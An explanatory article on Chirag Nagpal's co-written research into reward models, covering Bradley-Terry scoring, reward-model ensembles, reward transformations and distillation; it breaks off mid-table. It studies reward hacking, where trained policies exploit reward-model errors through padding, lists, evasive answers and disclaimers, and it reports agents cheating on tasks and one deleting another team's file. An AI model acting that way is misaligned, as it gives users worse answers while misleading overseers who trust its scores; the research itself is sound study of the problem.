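# Chirag Nagpal's work on reward models and reward hacking

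## Who is Chirag Nagpal, and what problem does his work address?

Chirag Nagpal is a machine-learning researcher who works on reinforcement learning for large language models. At Google Research, between 2023 and 2025, he co-wrote papers about reward models. A reward model learns from human judgements to give a language model's responses numerical scores. Developers use the scores to train a language model or to choose among its responses. The scores contain errors, though, and training can push a language model towards responses that score well only because of those errors. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is the main problem these papers address.

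### Career

Nagpal studied computer engineering in Pune, then finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023 under Artur Dubrawski. His doctoral research was on survival analysis, the branch of statistics that predicts how long it will take for an event to happen. The data are typically medical and often incomplete, because many patients leave a study before the event occurs. For those patients, researchers know only a minimum time to the event. Nagpal's best-known tools from that period, such as the software package auton-survival, handle this kind of data.

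Nagpal joined Google Research in spring 2023. His April 2026 CV describes the job as foundational research in language-model alignment. He also lists a contribution to Gemini 2.5 and reinforcement learning recipes that more than 100 Google staff used for alignment research on Gemma 2. He moved to Meta in spring 2025 and is now a research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs. By his own account, he leads safety post-training (the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from bulk text) for Avocado, Mango, Llama 4 and other product lines. This work includes reducing refusals of harmless requests and extending safety training to several languages and to images. In an earlier CV he also listed reward models for two versions of Llama 4, so his product work has included the topic of his Google papers.

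His public record is technical and consists of papers, software and two unpublished monographs that he wrote alone. One of the monographs links the standard model of human preferences to a standard model in survival analysis. He wrote all of his papers on reward hacking with coauthors, and the conclusions are theirs as well as his.

### His part in the papers

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that using a group of reward models instead of a single one reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Nagpal's role is clearest in this paper, which lists him as one of four core contributors among its twelve authors, along with Jacob Eisenstein, Alekh Agarwal and Jonathan Berant.

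For the others, the order of names is the main clue to Nagpal's role. The bibliography ML Anthology lists him second of seven authors, after Zihao Wang, on *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024), which reshapes reward scores before training. He is also second, after Amrith Setlur, on *Rewarding Progress* (2025), which is about process verifiers that score the steps of a model's reasoning, not just its final answer. He is sixth of seven on *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-N Alignment Policy* (2025) and eighth of twelve on *InfAlign* (2025), which trains a model to suit the way it will later be used. A middle position is little evidence of who did what, and on the best-of-n paper every name after the lead author's is in alphabetical order.

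### From human preferences to a reward model

Most of these papers start from the same training pipeline. In an invented example, someone asks a chatbot how long to hard-boil an egg. Response A is "About eleven minutes in boiling water." Response B is a paragraph on the nutritional value of eggs. A human rater reads both and prefers A. The prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response form one preference pair, and a training set holds tens of thousands of them.

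To turn such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It makes the chance of one response being preferred to another depend only on the difference between their rewards. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)),

where r is the reward and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half. If the reward model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5, the difference is 1.5 and the probability is about 0.82.

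Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the average logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the raters' actual choices. With the scores above, the egg pair contributes log 0.82, or about −0.20. If the two scores were swapped, the pair would contribute about −1.70, and training would push A's score up and B's score down.

### The constant that preferences cannot fix

Because only differences enter the formula, preference pairs leave something open. Add 10 to both egg scores. A now has 12.0 and B has 10.5, the difference is still 1.5, and the probability is still 0.82. In general, take any quantity C(x) that depends on the prompt but not on the response:

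(r(x, A) + C(x)) − (r(x, B) + C(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The constant cancels whatever its size, and it can differ from one prompt to the next. Two reward models can therefore fit the same preferences equally well but give very different raw scores. For the same reason, a response that scores 3 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than a response that scores 1 on another.

This doesn't harm the methods described below when they use a single reward model, because the constant shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount and doesn't change their order. But it matters when combining several reward models. If one model's constant for the egg prompt is 10 points below the others', a cautious researcher who takes the minimum score across the group will always get that model's score, and the other models will have no influence. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that medians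 and minimums of such scores are meaningless.

They fix this by adding a small term in training that penalises the square of the sum of the two rewards in each preference pair. For the egg pair, the sum is 2.5. Subtracting 1.25 from each score gives 0.75 and −0.75, which sum to zero and still differ by 1.5. The penalty pulls every reward model towards the same zero point without changing the preferences. Reward models that learn from labels on single responses, such as whether a summary is factually correct, do not have this problem.

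### Using the reward

The language model that developers want to improve is called the policy, because it is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The version they start from is the reference policy, which has usually been fine-tuned on good example responses.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to maximise

expected reward − λ × KL(policy ‖ reference policy).

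KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's. It is the average, over responses the policy produces, of the logarithm of each response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. The weight λ sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference policy.

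If the reference policy gives responses A and B half of the time each, its expected reward is 1.25. A policy that gives A 90% of the time has an expected reward of 1.85 and a KL divergence of about 0.37. At λ = 0.5 the penalty is 0.18, well below the gain of 0.60. At λ = 2 the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, but a smaller shift toward A still improves the objective. The best policy for this objective multiplies the reference policy's odds of A against B by e raised to the reward difference over λ. It gives A about 68% of the time when λ is 2 and about 95% when λ is 0.5.

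Best-of-n is simpler and involves no further training of the policy. The system samples n responses, scores them with the reward model and returns the one with the highest reward. In the egg example, best-of-2 returns A three times in four, since it fails only when both samples are B. Best-of-4 returns A about 94% of the time. Best-of-n takes more computation at the time of use, because the model must generate n answers for each one the user sees.

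To check whether any of this helped, researchers often report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge rates one model's response above another's, with ties counting as half. A model that wins 120 of 200 comparisons and ties 20 has a win rate of 65%. The choice of judge matters because the reward model used to train a policy will nearly always rate it as improved. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore used a separate, larger reward model as evaluator. Because that evaluator was trained on the same preference data and might share the smaller models' errors, they added a second judge, Google's PaLM 2 language model, which was not trained on those data. PaLM 2 compared each pair of responses eight times in each order, and the majority decided, so that a bias toward the first response would not determine the result.

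### Why optimisation runs into the errors

Reward hacking, which some papers call overoptimization, means gaining a high score by exploiting errors in the reward model, without the quality the score was meant to measure. The language model does not need to intend this. Searching for high-scoring responses is enough, because the search can turn up overrated responses as well as good ones.

These errors are fairly common. In *Helping or Herding?*, the small and medium-sized reward models picked the response that human raters preferred in only 67 to 69% of held-out dialogue pairs, and the large evaluator did so in 71.5%. Some of that shortfall probably reflects disagreement among the raters, but it is large enough that many of the misses could be real mistakes.

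A reward model's mistake can dominate the output even if it hardly shows in such a test. Suppose the egg example also has a response C, a long and confident essay that never gives a cooking time. Raters would dislike it, but the reward model scores it at 3.0, perhaps because longer responses tended to win in the training data. The reference policy writes C once in a hundred times and splits the rest evenly between A and B, so the error is almost invisible on ordinary samples. Optimizing harder against the same reward model makes C much more common. Best-of-64 returns C whenever it appears among the 64 samples, which happens about 47% of the time. Under RLHF, the best policy gives C about 12% of the time at λ = 0.5 and about 75% at λ = 0.2.

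In real systems, unlike in the toy example, training also makes the policy's responses less and less like the fixed set of responses the reward model learned from. The reward model must then score kinds of text on which nobody has checked it, and errors become more likely just as the policy comes to depend on the scores.

The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near its starting point, but it doesn't correct the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues add that even the starting policy's responses may differ from those in the preference data used to train the reward model, which usually come from another model. In their dialogue data, a separate model with 52 billion parameters wrote the responses. A strong penalty also blocks real improvements. In the egg example, setting λ to 2 keeps C rare, but the policy still gives the useless response B nearly a third of the time.

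Earlier experiments had shown the same effect. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one for RLHF and the other to evaluate the result. Both scores rose, but the gap between them widened as the policy moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this understates the problem, since both reward models came from the same pretraining and probably shared some errors. Gao and colleagues (2023) ran simulations in which they could define a "true" reward, and found that optimizing the learned reward far enough lowered the true one.

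Reward hacking in a broader sense remains common in current models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. Faisal also describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file another team was still using. These rates measure cheating by finished agents, not the narrower problem that Nagpal and his co-authors studied, which is how far a policy has exploited a reward model trained on human preferences.

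## Does combining several reward models stop reward hacking?

Combining several reward models reduces reward hacking, but only where the models make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and their co-authors tested this approach in *Helping or Herding?*, published at the Conference on Language Modeling in 2024.

In the egg example, the reward model overrated response C, the long essay with no cooking time, but a reward model from a separate training run might not. Suppose five models score C at 3.0, −0.3, −0.4, −0.5 and −0.8, and give the good answer A scores of 0.5 to 0.9. The first model alone would rank C highest. Eisenstein and colleagues tried four rules for combining the scores of such a group, called an ensemble, into one number. In this invented case, A gets the highest score under all four rules.

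| Rule | Score for A | Score for C |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Median | 0.70 | −0.40 |
| Minimum | 0.50 | −0.80 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.56 | −1.21 |

The last two rules are the cautious ones. Taking the minimum uses the lowest score any model gives, and subtracting the standard deviation lowers a response's score when the models disagree about it. The penalty on the sum of each pair's rewards gives all the scores the common zero point they need.

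### Twenty-five reward models per task

A reward model usually starts as a language model pretrained on a large amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it on human judgements. Both stages depend partly on chance, because a random seed affects things such as the model's starting parameters and training data.

Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five versions of Google's T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), changing only the seed between versions. They then fine-tuned each version five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size, and combined these into ensembles of five. The members of a pretrain ensemble come from different pretraining runs, while those of a finetune ensemble share one pretraining run and differ only in the fine-tuning seed. Finetune ensembles therefore take much less compute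 to produce.

The three tasks were summarising Reddit posts, continuing a helpful dialogue, and summarising news articles without contradicting them. The reward models learned from human preferences for the first two tasks and from labels for factual consistency for the third. The policy was a 770-million-parameter T5 model for summaries and a small PaLM 2 model for dialogue. The larger T5 evaluator assessed the results on all three tasks, and the prompted PaLM 2 model also assessed those on the first two.

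### Similar accuracy, different choices

The 25 models had similar accuracy on held-out preference data. The largest Reddit summarization models averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 16 summaries, they picked the same one only 40% of the time if their pretraining differed and 57% if it was the same, compared with about 6% for random choice.

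Some of that disagreement is harmless, since two summaries can be equally good, so the scores are more informative. When one of these models picked the best of 64 summaries, the average score it gave rose from 0.67 for a single sample to 2.88. Models with the same pretraining scored the chosen summaries at 2.63, and models with different pretraining scored them at 2.35. Scoring with differently pretrained models therefore removed about a quarter of the apparent gain, while scoring with models that shared the same pretraining removed only about half as much. The true shortfall may be more than a quarter, because all 25 models were trained on the same preference data and could share errors from it.

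This is an example of underspecification, in which training yields models that perform alike on familiar data but differently on unfamiliar data. RLHF made the differences larger. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the reward models agreed less on how to rank its summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak.

### What the ensembles gained

With the largest reward models and the mean rule, best-of-64 summaries beat the reference policy's in 85.3% of comparisons when a single reward model chose them, 87.3% when a finetune ensemble did and 90.0% when a pretrain ensemble did. In dialogue, the best-of-32 figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%. PaLM 2 also rated single models significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. It rated pretrain ensembles above finetune ensembles for summaries, but the difference in dialogue was not significant.

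The rule for combining the reward models' scores mattered less than which models were combined. Taking the plain mean usually worked best or nearly best. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller summarization models, whose scores probably varied more.

The size of the reward model mattered at least as much as combining several. In summarization, a single 770-million-parameter model had a win rate of 79.2%, compared with 73.1% for the best ensemble of five 220-million-parameter models. A single 3-billion-parameter model matched an ensemble of five 770-million-parameter models in summarization but did slightly worse than the ensemble in dialogue. A developer with a fixed budget might therefore do as well to train one larger reward model, although the judge in these tests was a larger T5 model trained on the same preferences.

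RLHF is a harder test because it moves the policy much further from the reference policy than best-of-n does. The table gives the T5 evaluator's average reward in dialogue after RLHF with the smallest reward models.

| KL weight | Single model | Finetune ensemble (mean) | Pretrain ensemble (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.100 | 1.432 | 1.497 | 1.506 |
| 0.050 | 1.028 | 1.503 | 1.750 |
| 0.025 | −0.349 | 0.041 | 1.220 |

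With a single reward model, quality is already falling at a weight of 0.05 and collapses at 0.025. With the pretrain ensemble, quality still improves at 0.05, then drops from 1.750 to 1.220. The ensemble allows more optimization before quality falls and makes the fall smaller, but doesn't prevent it.

Larger reward models were more robust. With 3-billion-parameter models, lowering the weight from 0.025 to 0.01 reduced the single model's score slightly, from 2.321 to 2.245, while the pretrain ensemble's score continued to rise, from 2.551 to 2.651. These scores may overstate how well the large models did. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more reward hacking in the policies trained with them than the T5 evaluator did, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

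### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then compared the trained policies' outputs with the preference data and found patterns that no ensemble had prevented. In dialogue, the share of answers in list format rose to roughly 50%, although lists made up only about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the data. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer stretches of the original post. In the factuality task, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, presumably because making fewer claims leaves fewer chances for error. Ensembles helped only slightly on that task, and pretrain ensembles did little better than finetune ones.

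The summary lengths suggest how this happens. Raters slightly preferred longer summaries, so every reward model could learn to reward length. Suppose five models each add between 0.08 and 0.12 to the score for every ten extra words. A five-word difference between two ordinary summaries changes the score by about 0.05, which hardly matters, but 100 extra words add between 0.8 and 1.2. Taking the mean of the five scores gives a bonus of 1.0, the minimum gives 0.8, and the mean minus the standard deviation gives 0.86. All three methods reward the padding, and the score looks trustworthy because the models agree closely.

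Earlier research on ensembles had found the same weakness. Disagreement between members is a good sign of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples, but it understates uncertainty far from the training data. Optimization pushes the policy's responses into those regions, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

### A more optimistic result

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, which appeared two months before *Helping or Herding?*. They used a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human raters, both to label the preference pairs and to judge the final results. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models. Model size ranged from 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters across ensembles, but the models within each ensemble differed only in their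 fine-tuning seed. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people.

With best-of-n sampling, they found no overoptimization, even at 12,500 samples per prompt, when they used the minimum score or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean. The plain mean did overoptimize when the labels were noisy. Final scores were up to about 30% higher than with a single reward model when labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance-adjusted mean reduced overoptimization, but they needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, to prevent it. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably hurt performance.

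The two papers partly agree. Both found that ensembles beat single models, and that neither ensembles nor a weak KL penalty alone is enough in every setting. The main difference is probably the source of the labels. If the gold model in Coste and colleagues' experiment scores lists too highly, lists count as good answers there, and a policy that produces only lists would pass. Random label flips also don't favour any one feature, whereas human preferences for length or format can mislead every ensemble member in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and looked for such habits directly.

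Coste and colleagues tracked reward and KL divergence during a training run. Eisenstein and colleagues also trained longer, taking a separate policy roughly to convergence at each KL weight, because a policy partway through a run may not yet produce the highest-scoring responses available at that KL divergence.

The disagreement over rules may plausibly also come from differences in model size and label noise. Coste and colleagues reported most of their results for reward models of 44 million parameters with noisy labels, where scores vary a lot between members and cautious rules help. That fits the small advantage of cautious rules among the smaller T5 models.

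### Building the differences in deliberately

Nagpal and seven co-authors used a family of reward models in another way in a follow-up paper, *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats et al., 2024). The paper starts from a weakness of direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats a response's reward as a constant times the logarithm of a ratio, the response's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference policy.

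Most pairs in a preference dataset have only one label. DPO treats that label as certain, and under the Bradley-Terry model only an infinite reward difference gives a probability of 1. Training therefore keeps increasing the reward difference between the two responses. It can drive the rejected response's probability towards zero, and because the loss depends only on the ratio of the two responses' probabilities, the preferred response may become very unlikely as well. The probability then goes to text that appears nowhere in the data.

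Distillation gives the policy a finite target. The developer first trains an ordinary reward model r, then trains the policy π to minimise the average over response pairs of

[r(x, A) − r(x, B) − λ(log(π(A|x)/π_ref(A|x)) − log(π(B|x)/π_ref(B|x)))]²,

where π_ref is the reference policy and λ plays the same role as the KL weight in RLHF. In the egg example the reward difference is 1.5. With λ = 0.5, the loss reaches zero when the policy's odds of A against B are e³, or about 20, times the reference policy's. If the reference policy is evenly split, that means giving A about 95% of the time, the same answer as RLHF. Fisch and colleagues prove that the two methods have the same optimum if the training pairs cover all possible responses. Distillation needs no new samples from the policy during training, and the developer can compute all the rewards in advance.

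A single reward model can still be wrong, so they extended the method to a family of reward models. They wanted a policy that improves on the reference policy even under the least favourable model in the family. Training computes the loss above for each reward model, keeps the smallest loss, and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. An ordinary ensemble with a minimum rule uses the lowest score for each response, whereas this method fits the policy to one model's reward differences. The penalty favours models that require little change from the reference policy.

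To test this, they created training sets of 30,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, with the longer summary winning in 20% to 80% of pairs, depending on the set. A separate "oracle" reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. The family consisted of five reward models, trained on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of comparisons. When the longer summary won in half the training pairs or fewer, all the distillation methods significantly outperformed DPO, and the family generally did best. When it won in more than 60%, distillation from a single reward model did best.

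The family seems to have worked because its members had opposite biases. When the training data favoured short summaries, the policy often matched a reward model that favoured long ones. But the researchers knew in advance that length was the problem and designed the family to address it. A family made of checkpoints from one reward model's training run gave no improvement. On ordinary dialogue data without an added bias, the benefit was small: the family's policy beat the reference policy in 65.8% of comparisons, against 64.2% for DPO.

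### Why adding more models has limits

In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) state more exactly when averaging reward models works. They prove that if the models' errors average out to zero across training runs, the policy's true reward approaches the ideal at a rate of 1/√n, where n is the number of models, so halving the shortfall takes about four times as many models. If every run learns to overrate length, the averaged reward will overrate it too, however many models are used. The paper leaves such systematic bias to future work.

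Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse that case. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is only as reliable as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.5, five judges count as 1.7 and no number of judges counts as more than two. Their estimate for a panel of four real reward models was about 1.5. This could be somewhat too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors the whole panel shares.

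They also prove that nobody can detect a fully shared error from the judges' scores alone. If all the judges overrate long answers by one point, their scores are the same as those accurate judges would give if long answers really were one point better. Measuring how much the judges disagree doesn't help, because a fully shared error doesn't make them disagree.

In the main experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of several school mathematics problems, and reward models chose among them. Averaging the scores of five reward models instead of using one raised the share of correct choices by 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. Only 3% of the language model's answers were right, so the test is weak evidence about stronger models.

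### Newer methods and larger models

Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) tried to get the benefit of an ensemble with less computation. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, they put several scoring heads on one shared language model. Each head gives a reward and an estimate of its own uncertainty, and training combines the most confident head's score with a worst-case score. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, they report better benchmark results than standard RLHF. But the heads share all their pretraining, and *Helping or Herding?* found that reward models with shared pretraining were less diverse than those pretrained separately.

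In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) train a reward model with eight internal expert modules, then merge the experts' parameters into a single ordinary model. With a 1.1-billion-parameter base, the better versions generally kept policy quality higher than four-model ensembles did using the mean, the minimum or a variance penalty. Quality still declined after its peak. The comparison also has a weak starting point, because their standard reward model picked the preferred response in only 44.6% of helpfulness pairs, which is worse than guessing.

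Fresh data may help more than either approach. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF, collecting new preferences on the latest policy's responses each time. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds, or averaging their parameters, gave no significant gain over using the newest one. Training one reward model on the pooled preferences from all rounds worked best. Ensembles came close when the reward models grew from 70 million to 160 million parameters, though even the larger size is very small.

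Ensembles of more varied reward models can do better. In image inpainting, where a model fills in missing parts of a picture, *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) reports that combining the choices of different reward models gave the best results and resisted hacking better than any single one. Each reward model had its own biases about brightness, composition and colour, which could partly cancel out.

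Combining varied models has not always prevented reward hacking, though. The largest reward models that Eisenstein and colleagues used for training had 3 billion parameters, and all came from one model family. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a test with four evaluators from different families (Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral), the smallest with 3 billion parameters. These were general language models that judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and the reward was the average log-probability they gave to the answer "Yes". Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The researchers could see the decline because the problems had known answers.

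## Does reshaping the reward score reduce reward hacking?

Reshaping reward scores can reduce reward hacking by giving less weight to very high scores, which are often the least reliable. It does not correct a reward model that ranks a bad answer above a good one. Nagpal co-wrote two papers that test this approach and was the sole author of a third on what the scores measure.

### What a reward score means

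Bradley-Terry scores show how likely a rater is to prefer one response to another, but not how much better the preferred response is. *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (Nagpal, 2025) explains this through the Cox proportional hazards model from survival analysis.

The hazard is the rate at which an event occurs at a given moment among people who have not yet had it. In the Cox model, each person's hazard is a shared baseline hazard multiplied by a number that is specific to that person and doesn't change over time. Nagpal replaces time with utility, such as a rater's score for a response. Few of the ratings for a low-hazard response stop at the low levels, so it tends to get high ratings.

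The link is easy to derive for two responses. Let s be the baseline probability that a rating exceeds some level. If A and B have hazard constants h_A and h_B, their ratings exceed that level with probabilities s^h_A and s^h_B. For independent ratings without ties, averaging over all the ratings B could get gives

P(A rated above B) = ∫₀¹ s^h_A · h_B · s^(h_B − 1) ds = h_B / (h_A + h_B).

Setting each reward to r = −log h turns this into σ(r_A − r_B), the Bradley-Terry formula. In the egg example, the reward difference of 1.5 means that A's hazard is 22% of B's, which again gives 1/(1 + 0.22) ≈ 0.82.

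The preferences don't include the baseline. They would be the same whether all the ratings lay between 4.0 and 4.1 or covered the whole scale. Nagpal suggests also collecting absolute ratings, which would let researchers estimate the baseline and recover how good responses are, but he reports no experiments.

The proportional hazards assumption also rules out some patterns of opinion. If answer A has a lower hazard than answer B, A must be more likely than B to exceed any given rating. This rule fails when half of raters love one answer and half hate it, while everybody finds the other acceptable. Nagpal warns that reward models will probably misestimate preferences on polarising topics.

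The problem appears once there are three responses. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) explains that in any model that uses only score differences, two preference probabilities determine the third. *Long Run Non‐Transitivity of Win Ratio and How to Rule It Out* (Demler and Győrffy‐Kerekes, 2026) gives a counterexample for clinical trials that also works for ratings. Response X gets a 2 from 60% of raters and a 5 from the rest. Y gets a 1 from 30% and a 4 from the rest, and Z always gets a 3. If the ratings are independent, X beats Y 58% of the time and Y beats Z 70% of the time. Bradley-Terry then implies that X beats Z 76% of the time, but X actually beats Z 40% of the time.

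Statisticians had used the connection for decades, though Nagpal calls it relatively little known. *Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2018) credits Allison and Christakis with showing in 1994 that Cox software can fit this kind of ranking model. Nagpal's contribution is to apply the connection to reward models and DPO. His title is slightly too strong, because some utilities without proportional hazards also produce Bradley-Terry preferences.

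### From score to utility

If a score measures only the odds of winning a comparison, there is no obvious reason to maximise the score itself rather than an increasing function of it, which would rank the responses in the same order. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) choose a function by first defining the goal, which is for the policy to sample from the reference policy's good responses. A response is "good" if a rater would prefer it to a chosen reference response.

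Let r_ref(x) be the reward of the reference response to prompt x. Under Bradley-Terry, response y is good with probability σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)). By Bayes' rule, its probability among the good responses is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × P(good | x, y).

Wang and colleagues raise the second factor to the power 1/λ, so that developers can control its strength. RLHF with a utility u has an optimal policy proportional to π_ref(y|x) × e^(u/λ). The two policies match if

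u(x, y) = log P(good | x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

The arbitrary constant for each prompt cancels.

The slope of this function is the probability that the response loses to the reference. An extra point of reward therefore adds almost a full point of utility when the response scores far below the reference, but almost nothing when it scores far above. Suppose one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With λ = 1, training on raw rewards multiplies the probability of the second relative to the first by about 10. Training on the transformed rewards multiplies it by only 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably tell two such responses apart.

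### Requiring every property at once

The same reasoning gives a way to combine reward models for different properties, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding the logarithms of probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the sum of the transformed rewards is the logarithm of the probability that a response is good on every property. The sum therefore acts as a logical AND.

Suppose one response has a 90% chance of beating the reference on each of the two properties, and another has a 45% chance on one and a 99% chance on the other. Their raw rewards have the same sum, so RLHF on that sum leaves their relative probability unchanged. RLHF on the transformed sum raises the probability of the balanced response relative to the other by a factor of (0.9 × 0.9)/(0.45 × 0.99), or about 1.8.

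Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, for a given prompt and response, the judgements on the two properties are independent. That may be false if, say, raters who find an answer harmful also tend to call it unhelpful. In this example it hardly matters, because the factor stays between about 1.8 and 2.0 under any dependence. But if a response has a 50% chance of being good on each property, its chance of being good on both could be anything from 0 to 50%, and the formula gives 25%.

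### Tests on helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained two 220-million-parameter T5 reward models on Anthropic's dialogue data, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The policy was a small PaLM 2 model. For helpfulness, the reference reward on each prompt was an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference policy's rewards. For harmlessness, it was the reward for a stock reply such as "I can't answer that".

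They trained policies at several KL weights and compared those that had moved equally far from the reference policy, because the transformation shrinks the rewards and a policy trained at the same KL weight would move less. At every distance, the transformed reward gave better win rates than the raw one, according to both a larger T5 evaluator and PaLM 2. Policies trained on the transformed reward gave fewer responses with very low or very high scores. They also used the list format found in *Helping or Herding?* less, and less often told users to consult a doctor, lawyer or other professional.

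Wang and colleagues tested both properties together by counting a response as a win only if it beat the reference policy's median on each. The transformed sum outperformed the best weighted average of raw rewards, even in best-of-n and in policies that had moved little from the reference policy. Reward hacking was slight in those cases, so the AND effect probably explains much of the gain there. The advantage was much larger for policies that had moved further.

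Neither part of the transformation helped alone. Subtracting the reference reward shifts all of a prompt's scores by the same amount, which leaves the RLHF optimum unchanged. Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting a reference made results worse, because it flattens the scores around zero, which has no fixed meaning across prompts. If a prompt's scores all lie far above zero, raising them further adds little reward, and if they all lie far below it, the transformation barely changes them.

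### What capping cannot correct

The transformation keeps the reward model's ranking. In the egg example, with A as the reference response, the bad essay C goes from 3.0 to −0.31, A from 2.0 to −0.69, and B from 0.5 to −1.70. C's lead over A falls from 1.0 to 0.38, but C still ranks first.

At λ = 0.2, the best policy gives C about 75% of the time with raw rewards and about 12% with transformed ones. Part of that drop comes from the smaller scale of the transformed scores. Raising λ to 0.3 for the raw rewards gives A nearly the same advantage over B as in the transformed case, and C then appears about 36% of the time. The transformation still cuts that share by two-thirds, but lowering λ to 0.05 raises it to about 98% even with transformed rewards. Best-of-n with a single reward model doesn't change, because it uses only the ranking, which the transformation preserves.

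Correcting the ranking requires a better reward model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) proposes one that builds the reward from a sparse set of factors. On a difficult benchmark, this reduced the correlation between reward and response length from 0.488 to 0.123.

### A utility function from economics

Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, reshape scores in a similar way. They borrow from the Inada conditions in economics, under which a first piece of bread is worth a great deal to a starving person and each further piece is worth less. Their transformation has a threshold τ for an acceptable score, a penalty factor β for scores below it, and a parameter γ that sets how quickly gains above it diminish. With the values they selected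 (τ = 0, β = 2, γ = 1), it is

u(r) = log(r + 1) if r > 0, and 2r if r ≤ 0.

A harmlessness score of −1 becomes −2, while a score of 3 becomes only 1.39. Unlike the log-sigmoid, this function has no upper limit, so raising an already high score still increases the reward slightly.

They used Gemma 2B for the policy and both reward models, and transformed only the harmlessness reward. They compared the resulting policy with one trained on the plain sum of the two rewards, using a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model as the judge. The new policy won 75% of the harmlessness comparisons that had a winner, but more than half were ties. With ties included, its win rate was 61% on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. The plain-sum policy showed obvious reward hacking. When a user asked how to test a surge protector, its response was a request for clarification followed by a smiley face and a disclaimer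 that it was not a doctor.

The results give little evidence that flattening high scores caused the improvement. Without the flattening, the harmlessness win rate fell from 61% to 57%, but the helpfulness win rate rose from 52% to 59%. Without the extra penalty for low scores, the helpfulness win rate fell to 27%, because the policy often avoided answering. The researchers tuned the transformation but not the weights in the plain sum, so a better-weighted sum might have narrowed the gap.

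### Outside tests of bounded rewards

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the log-sigmoid transformation against other methods. They trained Gemma 2 2B with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and used DeepSeek-V3 to compare the trained models' responses with the starting model's. The table gives win rates against the starting model, adjusted for response length; 50% means no improvement.

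| Training reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, 85th-percentile reference | 47.6% |
| Score from one reward model with averaged parameters | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of score minus reference score | 70.8% |

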